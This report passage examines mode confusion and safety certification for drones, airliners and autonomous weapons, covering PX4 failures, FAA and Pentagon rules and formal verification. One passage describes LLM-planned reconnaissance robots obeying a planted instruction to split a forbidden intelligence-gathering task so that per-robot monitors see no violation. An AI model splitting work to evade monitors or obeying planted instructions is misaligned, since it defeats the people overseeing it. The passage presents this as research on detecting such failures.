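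The display repair would not work against one of these. When an operator told a drone running PX4 to pause its mission, the visible mode could change to "Hold" while the drone flew on towards its next waypoint. One part of the software had registered the pause while another was still using the old target, so even an operator who carefully checked the correctly displayed mode would be misled about what the drone would do. In another case, PX4 accepted a new no-fly zone but did not reliably recheck the mission it was already flying, so the drone could enter the zone. A commander who withdraws permission to fire faces a similar risk if the weapon keeps acting on its earlier settings.

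Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, looked for mode failures in a search-and-rescue drone system by running 11,160 simulated flights. They varied when an operator changed the mode, and conditions such as wind and GPS noise. They found seven kinds of failure in how the system changed modes or states. The system's developers had found only one of them in 18 months of simulation and field tests.

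In one failure, the drone did not respond when an operator tried to take control during take-off. Requests made in the first second failed in all 20 runs, those made between one and five seconds failed in 65 per cent of runs, and later ones always worked. The early requests failed because take-off began in a different autopilot mode, in which they had no effect. The untimed model of the launcher could show that such a state exists, but not how long it lasts.

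Chambers and colleagues argue that formal verification is still impractical for a whole system of this kind and works only for well-defined parts. The logic that decides whether a weapon may fire is a good candidate for verification.

### Lost messages and machines without modes

The display repair depends on headquarters seeing the battery's current mode, but over a radio link it sees the last mode received. Suppose the crew selects automatic and the message reporting the change is lost. The commander checks her display, reads "semi-automatic" and orders the launchers to ready while a track is on the screen. The system fires, even though she checked the mode before giving the order and nobody changed it afterward.

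A better display would show "unknown" when it has received no recent report, and procedures would require the commander to treat "unknown" as "automatic". Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, applied this principle to a program that monitors a group of reconnaissance robots. When their messaging system detects missing reports, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "no violation". In simulations with lost and jammed messages, their monitor never gave a false all-clear, while an ordinary central monitor sometimes did.

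The display needs a working clock to show "unknown", because it has to measure how old the last report is. Borghoff and colleagues froze the clock of a safety device and then stopped its sensors. In all ten runs, the device did not detect the missing data and kept treating the last readings as valid. With a running clock and a limit of five seconds, it had flagged the missing data every time.

The model also assumes that the weapon has modes. A robot whose plans come from a large language model may have no setting that determines what it does next. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of four robots that must not assemble a complete intelligence profile of a protected site. The planners follow a planted instruction to divide the work. One robot collects the coordinates, another takes pictures, a third records communications and the fourth maps the access routes. Each action is allowed,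 so a monitor on each robot reports no violation, even though the robots have together assembled the prohibited profile. The researchers detected the violation by checking the robots' combined actions.

For weapons, an analyst could replace the planner in the model with a component that may request any action at any time, then check whether anything between the planner and the launcher would stop an unauthorised launch. The analyst then doesn't have to predict the planner's behaviour, but the safeguards between the planner and the launcher must prevent unauthorised launches on their own.

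How well that barrier works depends heavily on which software enforces it. When Borghoff and colleagues had the drone's steering software also enforce the safety device's veto, a corrupted version of that software ignored the veto, and the drone hit a building in all ten runs. The drone stopped in time in all ten runs when a separate program enforced the veto.

A barrier of this kind can stop a forbidden movement, but it can't check whether a target is real. In another test, the researchers fed the system forged radar, radio and camera reports of a nonexistent intruder. The system confirmed the threat in all twenty runs. The supervisor refused in ten runs and agreed in the other ten, and only the refusals prevented a mission. The experimenters had fixed these answers in advance, whereas a real supervisor would have had to decide from the same forged reports.

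## What aviation and military rules require of mode design

Airliner manufacturers must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots can follow the autopilot's modes, while manufacturers of American missile systems must satisfy the department that buys them. Neither group has to compare the machine with an operator's mental model, although the civil rules cover much the same issue in ordinary language.

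### What pilots must be able to see

The US rule for autopilots, flight directors and autothrottles is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR). It requires the aircraft to indicate the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, so the switches in Degani's car would not have complied. The rule also forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when pilots push the controls against it, as happened at Nagoya. The FAA proposed this version in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), after the Nagoya crash prompted a review of cockpit automation.

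The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply. Several of its recommendations match problems from earlier sections.

| FAA recommendation | Related problem |
|---|---|
| Flash or box a mode for about ten seconds when it goes from armed to engaged | Pilots never looked at 40 per cent of mode changes in one study |
| Display altitude capture, because pilot actions may have different effects while it is active | The MD-88 that climbed through 5,000 feet |
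| Make clear what the autopilot will do if the pilot selects a climb and then an altitude below the aircraft | The 737 that kept climbing after its crew dialled in a lower altitude |
| Prevent automatic trim from opposing the pilot in a way that causes unacceptable motion when the autopilot disconnects | Nagoya |

The FAA accepts that busy pilots may not notice a change of text on the mode display, and it recommends an additional alert if missing the change could be dangerous. Manufacturers need not display changes that make no difference to the crew, such as the switch from capturing a runway's radio beam to tracking it.

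A second rule, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers cockpit equipment in general. Behaviour that matters to the crew's tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene. In *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA interprets this to mean that pilots have enough information to know what the system will do after they act or the situation changes. Degani and Heymann apply much the same test to displays. The FAA also distinguishes a system's behaviour from its internal logic, much of which pilots don't need to know. Combéfis and Pecheur make a similar distinction when they merge machine states.

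The same guidance recommends that the action needed to arm or cancel a mode not depend on the mode the system is in. The MD-88's capture button, as Rushby modelled it, would not have met this recommendation.

The FAA does not apply the requirement for predictable behaviour to systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as electronic engine controls. Congress addressed a related problem after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which software pushed the nose down without a pilot command. The law, quoted in the FAA's *N 8110.120*, requires manufacturers to give the agency the design details and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical function without a crew command. This disclosure helps the FAA find such systems but does not make their transitions visible to pilots.

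### What counts as evidence

The FAA lists five kinds of evidence for cockpit design, and a manufacturer may need more than one.

| Evidence | What the manufacturer provides | Why it may miss mode confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system | The older system may contain a trap that crews have rarely met |
| Design description | Drawings, layouts or a design philosophy | It describes the intended design, not what pilots expect |
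| Calculation or analysis | A study without pilots using the equipment | The result depends on the method and its assumptions |
| Evaluation | A trial in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft | The equipment may differ from the final version, and FAA officials are usually absent |
| Test | A trial of the final design with an FAA official present | It covers only the situations that the crews meet |

A formal comparison with a mental model would count as analysis. The manufacturer could offer it, but the FAA might ask for proof that the method and software were valid. For new ways of managing displays, analysis is not enough by itself, and the manufacturer should also use a simulator or flight test.

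For flight guidance systems, the FAA suggests a cognitive task analysis, a study of what operators have to notice, know and decide. It also wants manufacturers to document their assumptions about pilots' training and skill. An analyst could build a mental model from this material, but the guidance doesn't call for checking that model against the autopilot's logic.

The FAA expects manufacturers to use "a representative range of pilots" when they assess the potential for confusion. If they cannot measure performance, they may use rating scales, questionnaires and interviews. Sarter and Woods's simulator study is a reason to treat the pilots' answers cautiously.

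### How many crews try the modes

Official guidance does not define a representative pilot in detail, according to GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, wrote the paper in response to the 737 MAX investigations. It recommends testing three to five crews, including crews from the certification authority. This number follows European guidance. The pilots should range from those with barely enough hours to fly the aircraft to those with more than 3,000.

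Ordinary airline pilots are the closest match to future users, but GAMA lets a manufacturer use its own pilots with airline experience if the authority approves. GAMA says that cost and scheduling make a fully representative group hard to assemble, and that repeated emergencies can tire airline pilots or teach them responses that are wrong on the aircraft they normally fly. A test pilot who helped develop the design or write the scenarios should not take part.

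Three to five crews are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of the crews that encounter it, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* such crews is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Crews caught by the trap | Chance of seeing it with 3 crews | Chance with 5 crews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the scenario includes the trap. Lüttgen and Carreno's small model of flight guidance accepted 14 events, so there are 14⁵ = 537,824 possible five-event sequences. Many would be equivalent or harmless, but no simulator programme could fly more than a small fraction of them.

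Training can also make the test easier than airline service. GAMA recommends preparing pilots well enough to rule out poor training as the cause of a mistake. This is a fair way to judge a design, but during the test the pilots may still remember a rare condition from their briefing. If Javaux is right, they would be less likely to remember it after 500 ordinary flights.

### What a software proof can earn

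A manufacturer seeking approval for aircraft software can use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The standards organisation RTCA published DO-333 in 2011.

To earn this credit, the manufacturer must write the relevant requirements or design in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the model's assumptions, and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Some tests on the real computer are still required.

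A check like the one on the A-7's mode tables could therefore help show that software requirements are consistent, and a proof could show that the program follows them. Neither would show that the requirements suit the pilot. For example, software that correctly implements the MD-88's original capture logic would still let the aircraft climb through its assigned altitude.

### The Pentagon's rules for weapon interfaces

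Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The department revised it in January 2023. The table compares the 2012 *DoDD 3000.09* with the current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Trained operators can readily understand the interface | Adds, as an example, showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will |
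| Feedback | "Traceable" feedback on system status | "Transparent" feedback on system status |
| Control | Clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | The same |
| Technology | No equivalent clause | Relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources |

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, links the new technology clause to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The new example in the first row is more useful for engagement modes. On a natural reading, a display that shows "launchers ready" but not that the system will fire at the next track does not meet the requirement.

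The directive also prohibits a dangerous transition, in which a semi-autonomous weapon loses communications and begins selecting and engaging targets that no authorised person has chosen. An analyst could write this prohibition directly as an invariant. The clause on activation is weaker, because a commander can have clear procedures for switching a function on and still not know that somebody else has done so.

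The rules may change again. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a committee vote, which alone does not make law. The same month, Just Security argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed updating.

The Department of Defense refers designers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The standard sorts software functions by how much control they have over hazardous equipment, and the category helps determine how thoroughly engineers must examine them. For a launch function that could kill someone by mistake, the standard works roughly as follows.

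| Engagement mode | Software's control | Required analysis, besides safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Needs a person to complete the command | Requirements, architecture and design |
| Automatic | Can act unless something intervenes | Requirements, architecture, design and code |

Changing the mode therefore moves the same launch software into a stricter category. Engineers should examine the launch software for the most demanding mode it can reach, and examine the software that selects the mode just as closely. If they assume that a person will always authorise the launch, they will miss the most important fault, a launch that no one authorised.

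The third American document, MIL-STD-1472H, sets human engineering criteria for controls, displays and software interfaces, and applies when a contract invokes it. A designer can meet criteria for legible labels and consistent controls by checking one screen at a time, but that may not reveal problems like the Patriot sequence of 2003, which depended on how two settings combined.

### Who checks, and what the public can see

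The FAA checks a manufacturer's evidence, but it can delegate some of this work to qualified people inside the company. GAMA notes that company test pilots with this authority may conduct certification tests and find that an aircraft complies. This delegation makes the civil system less independent. The system's rules and detailed guidance are public, but manufacturers' test reports usually are not.

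Under the military rules, the department that wants a weapon also approves it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the 2012 directive. When the organisation asked whether any had done so since, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have examined a particular weapon's mode changes.

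Military rules on testing with ordinary crews are stronger on paper than civil ones. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users can use the equipment effectively. Airliner certification has no equally firm requirement to test with line pilots. But a realistic military exercise can still follow a script, and Hawley saw problems in tests of Patriot upgrades when events departed from the script.

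The FAA and the Pentagon are both under pressure to approve equipment faster. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its rules for large aircraft that it expects to reduce the time and cost of certification while at least maintaining safety. The Pentagon is trying to buy and field counter-drone weapons faster (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Shorter programmes give crews less time to come across rare combinations of modes by chance.

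### Should formal analysis be compulsory?

The best reason to require a formal search for mode confusion is that it covers rare sequences of events that trials miss, as Rushby points out. The search need not take long, as Heitmeyer and her colleagues showed with the weapons panel.

The doubts come largely from people who use these methods. Bolton could not check his entire medical pump. Bredereke and Lankenau stress how hard it is to find out what operators believe, and Butler and colleagues warn that analysts may overlook a property. If a check were compulsory, a company that passed it might treat the result as proof that crews would not be confused, even though it had checked only one convenient mental model.

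In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard, 00-55, that required formal methods for safety-critical software in military equipment. In 2004 it moved to a broader standard, 00-56, under which contractors produce a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe for its intended use. Contractors can still include proofs, but they choose the methods and have to justify them. The change suggests that requiring one technique for every project was hard to sustain, though it does not show that the proofs had failed.

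A narrower requirement would avoid the weakest part of the analysis, the operator's mental model. Aircraft manufacturers could submit a list of every uncommanded mode change and ignored input, like the one Lüttgen and Carreno produced for flight guidance. Weapon contractors could list every event that changes who can cause a launch. Both would have to explain each entry but would not have to remove it, because many automatic transitions are useful. The FAA warns that too many protections can become a nuisance, and that crews may then find ways around them.

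Such a list would also improve the trials. The FAA and the manufacturer could have the three to five crews fly the most worrying sequences, rather than relying on a general scenario that might not include them.
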